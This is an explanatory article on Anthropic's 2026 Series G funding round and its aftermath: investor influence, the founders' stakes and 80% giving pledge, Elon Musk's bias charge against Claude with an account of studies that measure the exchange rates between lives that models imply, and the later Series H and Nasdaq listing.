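The dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of investors' power because their interests openly conflicted with the company's position. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use of Claude, and that label can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Axios estimated that the dispute put $60 billion of investors' money at risk.

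When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Lightspeed and ICONIQ canvassed other shareholders for a solution. They had to persuade the company, whereas investors who controlled it could have told management to accept the terms or replaced the directors who refused. The shareholders were also divided over whether Anthropic was right.

Shareholders could still have applied pressure in private, and any chief executive would find it hard to ignore calls from two large investors. But Anthropic had already risked a costly fight with the US government within weeks of raising $30 billion, which would be hard to explain if the investors had gained control of the company.

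The investors also did not stop paying, which was the most serious threat available to them. In May, Anthropic completed its Series H at more than twice the February share price. Anthropic was in a strong position because it was growing rapidly, and the outcome could be different in a year when its sales were falling and it badly needed cash. The dispute is therefore good evidence that investors lacked control in early 2026, but weaker evidence that a future board could resist them.

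### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the weakened pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

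The central charge has some support in Anthropic's filing. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic puts self-improving AI at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. He also finds that the company will not slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. That position matches the reasoning behind the February change.

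The number of signatures is weak evidence of who caused this. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. The statement also relies partly on the pause decision, so it is not separate evidence that the Series G changed Anthropic's behaviour.

The founders' own choices explain Anthropic's conduct at least as plausibly as its investors' influence does. The founders chose to build leading models, raised the money to do it and kept enough power to change course. Since the IPO they have also held a majority of the general vote, which makes it much harder to blame outside shareholders for what the company does next.

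## What did the round do for the founders' wealth, and what is their 80% pledge?

The Series G nearly doubled the value of each co-founder's shares, to between $6 billion and $7 billion. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The pledge is not legally binding, and they have set no deadline and named no recipients.

### What each founder owns

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the founders' roles. FutureSearch (2026), which estimates the fortunes of people in AI, reports the share counts from the final prospectus.

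| Co-founder | Role | Shares after the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240.8 million |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240.0 million |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research, which studies how models work inside | 239.5 million |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 239.0 million |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238.9 million |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 238.0 million |
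| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 237.3 million |

Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price of $83.

People often call Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding, an eighth co-founder. Anthropic excludes him from the term in its registration statement, so the pledge as worded there doesn't cover him. The company did not disclose his stake.

### The estimates published at the time

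Nobody outside the company knew the founders' exact stakes in February, so published figures for their wealth were estimates. NewsX's *Who Is Dario Amodei?* put Amodei's wealth at $7 billion after the round, up from $3.7 billion. The encyclopedia article *Dario Amodei* attributes the $7 billion to Forbes. If nearly all of his wealth was Anthropic stock, these figures imply a stake of 2.0% at the $183 billion valuation and 1.8% at $380 billion.

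Estimates of the founders' wealth differed much more after the Series H in May. Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* assumed that each founder owned just over 1.7% of the company. Bloomberg assumed less than 1% and estimated almost $8 billion each, according to NDTV. Anthropic declined to comment.

The October registration statement showed that each founder had about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg calculates that this was roughly 1.4% of the company and worth about $14 billion at the Series H price. Forbes's estimate was about a sixth too high, and Bloomberg's was more than 40% too low.

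The February estimate was probably too high as well. If the founders held about as many shares then as in October, each founder's stake was worth $6.2 billion, and the seven together owned about 11.5% of the company, not the 13% that Forbes's figure implies.

### One stake at three prices

The table covers a shareholder with 24 million shares before the ten-for-one split and 240 million after it, roughly what each founder holds. It assumes the shareholder sold no shares and received none except through the split.

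| | Price per share | Value of the stake | Share of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series F, $183 billion | $140.97 | $3.4 billion | 1.85% |
| Series G, $380 billion | $259.14 | $6.2 billion | 1.64% |
| IPO, about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 (after the split) | $19.9 billion | 1.33% |

Dilution reduced the holder's percentage at each step. Without it, the stake would have been worth $7.0 billion in February (1.85% of $380 billion). The stake still gained $2.8 billion in value between the Series F and the Series G because the higher share price outweighed the dilution.

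By this calculation, the seven founders together became about $20 billion richer on paper between the two rounds, though none of the $30 billion raised went to them.

### Why this was paper wealth

The founders could not sell their shares on a stock exchange in February. Anthropic arranged for staff to sell some shares privately that month, but no such sale could have turned stakes as large as the founders' into cash. The $259.14 price also applied to preferred stock, which had a repayment claim that the founders' common stock lacked.

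The IPO gave each founder a first large payment. Each sold about 3.4 million shares for roughly $280 million before tax, according to FutureSearch. That was about 1.4% of each founder's holding. Together, the founders' sales match the 23.6 million shares Anthropic listed for sale by existing stockholders.

A lock-up, an agreement not to sell after a listing, prevents the founders from selling more stock for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). It can end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders may be able to sell part of their stock after about 180 days.

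The seven founders would struggle to sell all their shares quickly even without a lock-up. They own about 1.67 billion shares, 1.7 times the 980 million in Anthropic's public offering. Selling that many would push the price down, and investors might take it as a sign that the founders had lost confidence.

The value can also change quickly. The share price fell from $97.17 at the close on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November. A founder with 239 million shares lost about $2.3 billion on paper in those two trading days.

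### What the founders promised

Dario Amodei stated the pledge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI that he published on 26 January 2026, 17 days before Anthropic announced the Series G. "All of Anthropic’s co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth," he wrote.

The sentence comes in a passage on what to do if AI takes many people's jobs. Amodei argues that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and criticises what he sees as a common view in the technology industry that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless. He does not expect private giving to be enough, and also calls for government intervention, including progressive taxation. He describes all his proposals as ways to buy time.

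The pledge is narrower in the registration statement, where the founders commit "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic", according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. This covers only their Anthropic shares, whereas a pledge of 80% of their wealth would also include houses, cash and other investments. The difference is small as long as nearly all their wealth is in Anthropic stock, but it could grow as they sell shares.

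A founder who sold half their shares, kept the cash and gave away 80% of the rest would have donated only 40% of their original stake. They would have broken the promise in Amodei's essay but could claim to have kept the one in the filing. Nothing suggests that any of the founders plans to do this. The founders could remove the doubt by stating which date they will use to calculate the 80%.

The pledge does not legally bind the founders. Canelakes quotes Anthropic's description of the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. They could give to working charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds.

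The pledge's estimated value depends on the share price. Sataua calculated $79.4 billion at the Series H price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives $112 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share. The higher figure is 80% of the 1.69 billion shares the founders held before the offering, multiplied by the IPO price.

Rich people's past pledges give some reason to doubt that the founders will fulfill theirs. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI industry donors to act with more urgency because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

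### Shares already given, and who votes them

Dario Amodei has already given some stock away. The registration statement lists 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which he no longer owns but still votes, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $380 million at the IPO price. If they count towards his pledge, he has completed a little over 2% of it.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money and can take a tax deduction immediately, then recommends over the following years which organisations should receive it. US law sets no minimum yearly payout for the account, so the money can take a long time to reach anyone who needs it.

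Amodei votes the shares through proxies, agreements that let one person cast another's votes. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies from charities that own its stock. These presumably cover the 4.6 million shares. The charities receive any profit from the shares, but they cannot take back the votes just because they disagree with him.

The two agreements add almost nothing to Amodei's power today, because the founders already control the general vote. Such agreements would matter more if the founders gave away all the promised shares on the same terms. The founders would then keep the votes on about 1.34 billion shares, or at least 14% of the Class A stock. A block of that size could be important when the founders cannot agree among themselves, because their special share then generally follows the Class A vote.

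### How the founders can give away the money and keep control

The founders' majority vote comes from the single Class F share that their joint company holds, so it does not depend on how much stock they own. A founder can remain a member of that company by keeping just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the IPO, according to Sataua. For a founder with 239 million shares, the arithmetic is:

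- Giving away 80% would leave 47.8 million shares, worth $4.0 billion at the IPO price.
- Staying in the company requires only 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million.

The founders could therefore keep their pledge and still own ten times the minimum. In his essay, Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. Since he wrote that, the founders have gained more formal power over Anthropic, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board.

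There is a reasonable case for keeping votes separate from donated shares. If votes went with the shares, each large gift would move control of Anthropic towards charities or whoever bought the shares from them, giving founders who wanted to protect the company's mission a reason to delay giving. But separating them also means that the pledge does nothing to make the founders more accountable.

### Employees' pledges and company matching

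About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares through its equity donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff.

If a longer-serving engineer gives $1 million of stock to charity, Anthropic adds $3 million. Pollard reports that the company contributes non-voting Class N shares.

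TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share, or an average of $2.30 for every dollar pledged. If all the gifts qualify for one of the two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged value came from longer-serving staff.

The matching dilutes other shareholders, although Anthropic spends no cash on it. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the resulting accounting expense as a cost to them. The estimated $53 billion equals about 3% of the company. Series G investors could have known about this in general terms, since Amodei's January essay mentioned staff pledges worth billions and the company's commitment to match them.

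Most of this stock will not reach charities until 2027. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring, according to Pollard, and shares in donor-advised funds can take even longer to reach charities.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a separate Public Benefit Fund. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026), Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme would together dedicate about 20% of its shares to public benefit. The figures above add up to closer to 18%, with 5% from the fund, 8% from the founders and a little under 5% from employees and matching. The founders can withdraw their pledges, which make up nearly half of that total.

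### Does the pledge weaken the pull of money?

The most important argument for the pledge is that it could help the founders choose safety over profit. If delaying a risky model cut the share price by 10%, a founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $2 billion on paper. If that founder expected to give away 80%, their personal loss would be $400 million, and the other $1.6 billion would come out of future donations.

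But someone who cares about those donations may mind losing them just as much. The pledge could give a founder a moral reason to keep growing the company, because a higher share price would pay for more medicine or more safety research. Sam Bankman-Fried, an early Anthropic investor, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. His case is extreme, but it shows that planning to give money away doesn't stop a person from taking terrible risks to get it.

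The matching programme gives staff a similar incentive. If an employee gives $1 million and receives the highest match, the value of the resulting $4 million donation depends on Anthropic's share price until the charity sells the stock.

The pledge probably reduces greed as a motive, though perhaps not by much, since few people would live differently on $20 billion than on $4 billion. It has much less effect on the desire to stay ahead of rivals, which explains Anthropic's weaker pause commitment in February better than greed does.

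### Fortunes and influence that would remain

Critics can fairly object that the founders would still be extremely rich. If all seven kept 20% of their shares, they would have about $28 billion between them at the IPO price. They would also have great influence over charities. The $112 billion they have promised is about 18% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, and organisations hoping for some of it have a reason not to offend the founders.

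The founders' defenders can answer that wealthy founders usually keep much more. A founder who gave nothing would be five times as rich as one who gave away 80%, and could still use the money to influence charities or politics. The founders also can't spend money on themselves once they have given it away.

The objection about influence remains strong because the founders have not said who will decide where the money goes. If the seven of them chose grants through their own foundations, they would have far more power than if independent trustees chose the grants or poor households received the cash directly. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends such payments, has spent months preparing to grow in case donations from the AI industry arrive, according to Pollard.

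One of the few gifts reported in advance would go to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that at least one founder would soon donate to it, but he did not give an amount in the comments Pollard reports.

### Could the money shape AI policy?

Some recipients of the founders' donations may work on rules that affect Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder started by the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supports AI safety work alongside global health and animal welfare. If the founders fund similar work, researchers who test Anthropic's models or advise governments could come to depend on money from its owners. That could make them more careful about criticising the company, even if nobody told them to be.

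A charity that receives Anthropic stock has a more direct conflict of interest until it sells, because a law that slowed the company could reduce the value of the charity's shares.

The founders can reply that AI safety research needs money and that people who take the danger seriously are the most likely to provide it. Refusing to fund the field could weaken it without making it more independent. US charities also cannot campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Anthropic does not need the founders' charitable money to influence policy. In 2026 it gave $40 million directly to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards, according to Canelakes.

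Charities can still influence policy within those limits, since research and expert advice can shape a law without lobbying. The founders could reduce the problem by publishing their grants and letting people with no stake in Anthropic choose who receives the AI policy grants. Recipients can protect themselves too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

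## Why did Elon Musk call Claude "misanthropic and evil"?

Elon Musk replied on X to Anthropic's announcement of the Series G on 12 February 2026. "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men," he wrote, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told Anthropic to "Fix it."

Some evidence supports part of Musk's charge. In tests from late 2025 that made AI models choose whose lives to save, Claude favoured Black people over white people and women over men. But the same tests contradict most of what he said about Asians, and they don't show that Claude treats anyone worse in ordinary use.

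### Musk's interest

Musk's company xAI sells Grok, a chatbot that competes directly with Claude. SpaceX, which he also runs, bought xAI in February 2026. He therefore stood to gain if customers or investors thought badly of Anthropic, although some investors, including Sequoia, owned shares in both xAI and Anthropic.

He also had a recent grievance against Anthropic, which had reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude in January. Musk wrote on 15 January that Anthropic had "done something special with coding", but that the cut-off was "not good for their karma". Two weeks later he joked that the most ironic fate for a company with Anthropic's name would be to become misanthropic, and he repeated the joke in his February reply.

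Musk's complaints about Anthropic went beyond bias. In September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible ...", according to the Miami Herald. In February 2026 he also accused the company of stealing training data "at massive scale" and of hating Western civilisation.

Fox Business could not immediately reach Anthropic for comment.

### Where the charge probably came from

Musk cited no evidence in his reply. *The Manufactured Morality of Billionaire AI* (Shene, 2025), a blog post hostile to Musk, reports that three months earlier he had said a study proved Grok was the only AI that weighed all human lives equally.

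That study was probably one by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, which the online magazine Pirate Wires published in October 2025. It concluded that most models valued the lives of men and white people less than other lives, and that only Grok was truly egalitarian. A follow-up in December covered sexual orientation. Musk's list of groups closely matches the categories in the two studies.

Arctotherium reused the method and code from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Several of the paper's researchers, including Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety.

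### How to calculate an exchange rate between lives

Economists can work out how much someone values apples compared with oranges by offering them many different bundles of the two and recording which they choose. Mazeika and colleagues used the same approach to work out how much language models value many kinds of outcomes, including saved lives. Their method has four steps.

1. **Forced choices.** The researchers show a model two outcomes, such as saving 100 people from one country or 200 from another. They ask which state of the world it would prefer and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually ask ten times and also swap the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter.
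2. **A utility for each outcome.** They give each outcome an average utility, μ, and some random variation, σ, and adjust these numbers until they fit the choices as well as possible. The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. No gap gives 50%, and a gap of one unit gives 84% if the square root equals 1.
3. **A curve for each group.** They fit the utility of saving N people to the formula a × ln(N) + b. The slope, a, measures how much the model responds to larger numbers, and b measures how highly it rates the group.
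4. **The exchange rate.** They find the numbers of people at which two groups' curves give the same utility. If one person from the first group has the same utility as eight from the second, the rate is 8 to 1.

A high exchange rate can result from a strong preference, but also from a model's low sensitivity to numbers. The table shows two invented models with the same rate, assuming the slope is the same for both groups and the square root in step 2 equals 1.

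| | Model that responds to numbers (a = 1) | Model that barely does (a = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the favoured group when numbers are equal | 98% of the time | 66% |
| Chooses to save 200 people over 100 from the same group | 76% | 56% |
| Exchange rate | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The first model almost always favours one group. The second has a mild preference, but it hardly distinguishes 100 lives from 200, so it takes a very large number of people to outweigh that preference. We can't tell from the rate alone which kind of model we have.

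### The numbers for Claude, GPT and Grok

Mazeika and colleagues tested an older Claude model and an older Grok, but the exchange rates between human lives that they published in February 2025 were for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Arctotherium ran the tests on newer models and added race and sex. The table gives the main results. The comparison between countries comes from Aigazine, and the other results come from Statement's news summary, *Are AI models racist?*

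| Model | Lives the model treated as equal |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 white people and 1 Black person |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 Black people and 1 South Asian person |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 people from the UK and 1 from China |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 men and 1 woman |
| GPT-5 | 20 white people and 1 person of another race |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 heterosexual people and 1 bisexual person |
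| GPT-5 Mini | 4.35 men and 1 woman |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.04 white people and 1 Black person |

Some OpenAI models did worse than Claude on race and sex. GPT-5's racial gap was more than twice Claude Sonnet's, and GPT-5 Mini put a much lower value on men than Claude Haiku did, so Musk's charge would have applied at least as well to OpenAI.

Mazeika and colleagues had already found that the values of different companies' models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. If so, Claude's answers probably reflect more of the text that most developers use than anything particular to Anthropic. Grok's near-equal rates show that a developer can get a different result, and Arctotherium believed xAI had done so deliberately.

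### Did the question create the answer?

Critics object first to the wording. The models had to choose which state of the world they preferred, without being clearly told that everyone in the other option would die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of good news and pick the more surprising one. In a rerun with GPT-4o that specified who would die in each case, the model's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

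The labels also affected the rankings. In the October tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among immigration groups and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, though the two terms describe largely the same people. Claude seems to have been reacting partly to the tone of the words. It may have reacted the same way to "white" or "men", which appear in many angry arguments online.

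Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options, and found that GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated. This is good evidence that the answers were not random, but weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate. Two sets of utilities can be highly correlated overall and still differ in the small gaps between groups, which the exchange-rate calculation magnifies.

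The second objection is that the models had no option to rate the lives as equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. When GPT-4o could choose the midpoint, it consistently rated lives from different countries as equal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends" across a wider set of questions about their preferences. The models chose one of these options between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

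But forcing a choice doesn't by itself explain a consistent tilt. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a preference often pick the same letter every time. Swapping the options turns those answers into an even split, so an indifferent model's rate should be close to 1 to 1, but Claude's wasn't.

The two findings are compatible, since a person might say that all lives are equal and still lean one way when made to answer instantly. Time to think seems to matter for models too. Mazeika has said that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models can reason before answering, so the large ratios are best understood as a measure of snap judgements.

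### Would Claude act on these preferences?

The third objection is that choosing a letter is not the same as making a decision. Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this by asking the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance when there are many options. But choosing a painting is very different from deciding whom a hospital should treat.

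Real decisions also come with much more information than these questions gave. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) studies how added context pushes models towards one group or another in settings such as emergency triage and visa processing. It treats the exchange rate as something context can shift, so a single figure for Claude is hard to apply to any real case.

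Other recent tests found much smaller differences, though they asked different questions:

- *EconEvals* (2025) gave models user names that Americans associate with white or Black people and measured how patient the models were in financial choices. Race made no significant difference for any model. Sex made a difference only for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose average implied interest rate was 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's.
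- *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested how seven models settled disagreements about citizenship, work, family and education. They sided with the woman between 51.8% and 54.6% of the time. The tests did not include Claude or Grok.

These results make it less likely that an 8-to-1 ratio in an artificial choice leads to anything similar in practice. But neither test is about saving lives, and the second provides no direct evidence about Claude. A better test would give Claude thousands of medical or job applications that differed only in the person's race or sex, and compare its decisions.

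The Center for AI Safety has since applied a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3. Its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* asks models for a brief reason before each choice and ranks prominent people, companies and countries. It doesn't rank races, sexes or sexual orientations, so it can't show whether the gaps Musk complained about have closed.

### What Musk got right and wrong

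Musk's claim is strongest for white people and men. The October tests showed that Claude had a clear preference against both groups. Few people would want a model to have this preference even in snap judgements, because someone could use Claude in a system that makes quick decisions without giving it time to reason.

Musk was mostly wrong about Asians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave South Asians the highest value of any racial group, nearly 18 times that of white people, and valued Chinese lives above British ones. It did rate people from China below those from India, Pakistan and Nigeria, which is the closest thing to support for "especially Chinese". The table's figure for heterosexuals is for GPT-5, so it can't support a claim about Claude.

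"Hates" is also much too strong. A model that would rather save one group than another in a forced choice may still give everyone the same help, and these tests don't show that Claude wishes harm on anyone.

Grok's result also doesn't show that it values everyone equally. In a January 2026 test reported by The Decoder, newer Grok models always chose Musk as their favourite person from a list, while an older one had preferred Gandhi. Futurism's *"MechaHitler" Strikes Back* reports that when users asked Grok in December 2025 to weigh Musk's mind against other people's lives, its reasoning relied on his importance to human progress. xAI appears to have removed most of the racial gap but not Grok's bias towards Musk.

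### From critic to landlord

Musk continued his attacks in March, when he asked whether any company was more hypocritical than Anthropic. On 6 May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all the capacity of Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, which came to more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 程.

Musk now said that nobody he had met at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector". Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal had little to do with Anthropic. SpaceX was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, and a large customer would look good in its prospectus.

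SpaceX's registration statement gave the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That would total about $44 billion from July 2026, when an introductory discount ended. But either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could be sure of only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, at any time. Anthropic risked a competitor taking away a large part of its compute at short notice. The two companies later expanded the arrangement, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic's filings put its possible spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion.

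In July an X user pointed out that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off its compute. He replied that he wouldn't. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he also said "I was clearly wrong" about the company and that nobody else had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. He had launched Grok 4.5 a day earlier, so the praise didn't help his own product. But SpaceX benefited if investors believed that Anthropic, its tenant, would keep growing and paying rent.

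Musk's admission was about the quality of Anthropic's models and its chances of winning, not bias. When his tone changed in May, he had a new contract but no new test results to cite. By October he was defending Anthropic's ban on users who are repeatedly cruel to its models. He wrote, "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*).

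## How did the round lead to the stock market listing, and how did its investors fare?

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq nine months after the Series G. Shares bought at the full Series G price were worth 3.2 times what investors had paid at the IPO price of $83, and about 4.7 times what they had paid by the close on 3 December 2026. Nearly all of this gain was still unrealized, because most early investors had agreed not to sell until at least 15 December.

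The round gave Anthropic enough cash to wait before listing, and the company raised another $65 billion privately before it filed to go public.

### What people expected in February

By February many people expected a listing, but nobody knew when it would come. The Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for an IPO that could take place as early as 2026. The report was correct, and the first page of Anthropic's registration statement lists seven of the firm's lawyers. SiliconANGLE suggested in January that the Series G could be the last private round, but it was not. Employees seem to have expected a listing too, since many kept their stock for the IPO instead of selling it in the February share sale.

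The size of the round made a stock market listing more likely. Venture funds normally have to return money to their backers within about ten years, so they eventually need to sell their shares. Very few companies could afford to buy Anthropic at $380 billion, and competition regulators would probably have stopped the ones that could. A listing was the only realistic way for all the investors to sell.

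Three months after the February round, private investors supplied more than twice as much money. This weakened the argument that a company needing ever larger sums may run out of private investors.

The $30 billion could have delayed a listing. A company with plenty of cash can stay private, which spares it from publishing its accounts every quarter. Anthropic's 2025 accounts would have worried some buyers because its compute bill was larger than its revenue.

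*What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) gives two examples of large companies that put off listing by raising money privately. Databricks went through its Series I, J and K in about two and a half years. The payments company Stripe raised $6.5 billion in 2023 so that employees could sell shares and pay their tax bills, though it said it did not need the money itself. Anthropic's staff share sale in February eased the same kind of pressure to list.

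Waiting until the autumn helped Anthropic because it could then show the public three straight quarters in which revenue exceeded compute costs.

### The Series H

Anthropic announced the Series H on 28 May, 15 weeks after the Series G. It raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The full share price rose from $259.14 to $589.01, so Series G investors had more than doubled their money on paper.

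The new investors included Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make the memory chips that AI data centres need. Roytburg wrote that Anthropic "almost surely won't need a Series I", because it was reportedly preparing to go public within months. She was right about Anthropic, but OpenAI, which she also described as close to filing, now plans to list in 2027.

Only part of the stock in the Series H sold at the full price. Forge's data show two very different groups of shares:

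| Price per share | Shares | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $589.01 | 101.0 million | $59.5 billion |
| $50.48 | 70.7 million | $3.6 billion |
| $20.93 | 92.8 million | $1.9 billion |

The cheaper shares probably came from old convertible notes, as in the Series G. Their holders paid $5.5 billion for stock worth about $96 billion at the full price.

The Series H diluted earlier investors by less than the full 264 million shares that Anthropic issued. The share count implied by its valuation rose by only 172 million, so at least 92 million of the new shares must already have been in the February count. The price Series G investors paid therefore reflected some of this dilution.

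Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in its Series H just before its planned IPO. A private round can close within weeks, whereas an IPO takes months and can fail if the market falls. Anthropic had just signed very large compute contracts, and the Series H let it honour them for some time even if it had to postpone the listing.

### From filing to first trade

On 1 June, four days after the Series H, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator. A confidential filing lets a company answer the regulator's questions before competitors see its accounts. Anthropic said the filing gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions.

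Anthropic then filed publicly on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) gave the stock symbol, ANT, but no price or number of shares. US rules require at least 15 days between a public filing and the start of formal marketing to investors. Fifteen days after its filing, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

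AI stocks were falling at the time. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that a weak offering could hurt confidence in the whole sector.

Strong demand let Anthropic increase both the price and the size of the sale. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83, about 6% above the top of the price range. In the Series G it had met heavy demand by selling more shares at an unchanged price.

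Trading began on 19 November, and Anthropic announced the next day that the sale had closed. The underwriters had also used their right to buy another 147 million shares at $83. News reports give four different totals for the money raised:

| Total | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $81.3 billion | The 980 million shares first sold |
| $93.5 billion | Those shares and the underwriters' extra 147 million |
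| $107.3 billion | The first 980 million shares and the private placement |
| $119.5 billion | The whole offering and the private placement |

Seven technology companies paid $26.0 billion for non-voting stock in the private placement. Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, nearly four times what it had raised in February, and existing stockholders who sold shares received the other $1.9 billion.

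### The return on Series G shares

After the ten-for-one split in September, the full Series G price equals $25.91 a share, provided the split also applied to preferred stock. The company's statement, as Eastmoney reports it, covers Class A and Class N common stock and does not mention preferred stock. But conversion terms normally adjust for a split, so that each old preferred share converts into ten new common shares.

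The split must have included the preferred stock. The Series H valuation implied about 1.6 billion shares, and Anthropic had about 13.4 billion outstanding after the IPO, which is more than a split of the common stock alone could have produced.

The return at the IPO price is therefore:

$83.00 ÷ $25.91 = 3.2

An investor who put $1 billion into the Series G at the full price held stock worth $3.2 billion at the IPO. GIC and Coatue reportedly invested about $1.5 billion each in February, and each stake would have been worth about $4.8 billion at the IPO. An employee who sold $1 million of stock at the same price in the February staff sale gave up shares worth $3.2 million in November.

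Investors in the full-price part of the Series G bought 1,128 million shares, adjusted for the split, for $29.2 billion in February. By coincidence, IPO investors bought almost the same number, 1,127 million, for $93.5 billion in November.

The table shows how much $1 invested at different times was worth. The price was lowest in the week after the listing.

| Bought in | Price after the split | At the IPO price, $83.00 | At the low, $73.85 | At the 3 December close, about $121 |
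| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.89 | $5.24 | $8.59 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.20 | $2.85 | $4.67 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.41 | $1.25 | $2.06 |
| IPO, November 2026 | $83.00 | $1.00 | $0.89 | $1.46 |
| First trade on Nasdaq | $111.50 | $0.74 | $0.66 | $1.09 |

The holders of the small G-3 block did far better. Their split-adjusted price was $2.09 a share, and the shares were worth nearly 40 times that at the IPO. If the shares came from old convertible notes, though, these investors had lent the money much earlier and taken more risk.

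The whole gain came from growth in sales. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, while the ratio of its valuation to that revenue fell from 27 in the Series G to about 18 at the IPO price.

Series G investors also lost the repayment claim attached to their preferred stock in the listing. All 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the IPO were common stock, so the preferred stock had converted. Without that claim, these investors now lose money if the share price falls below $25.91.

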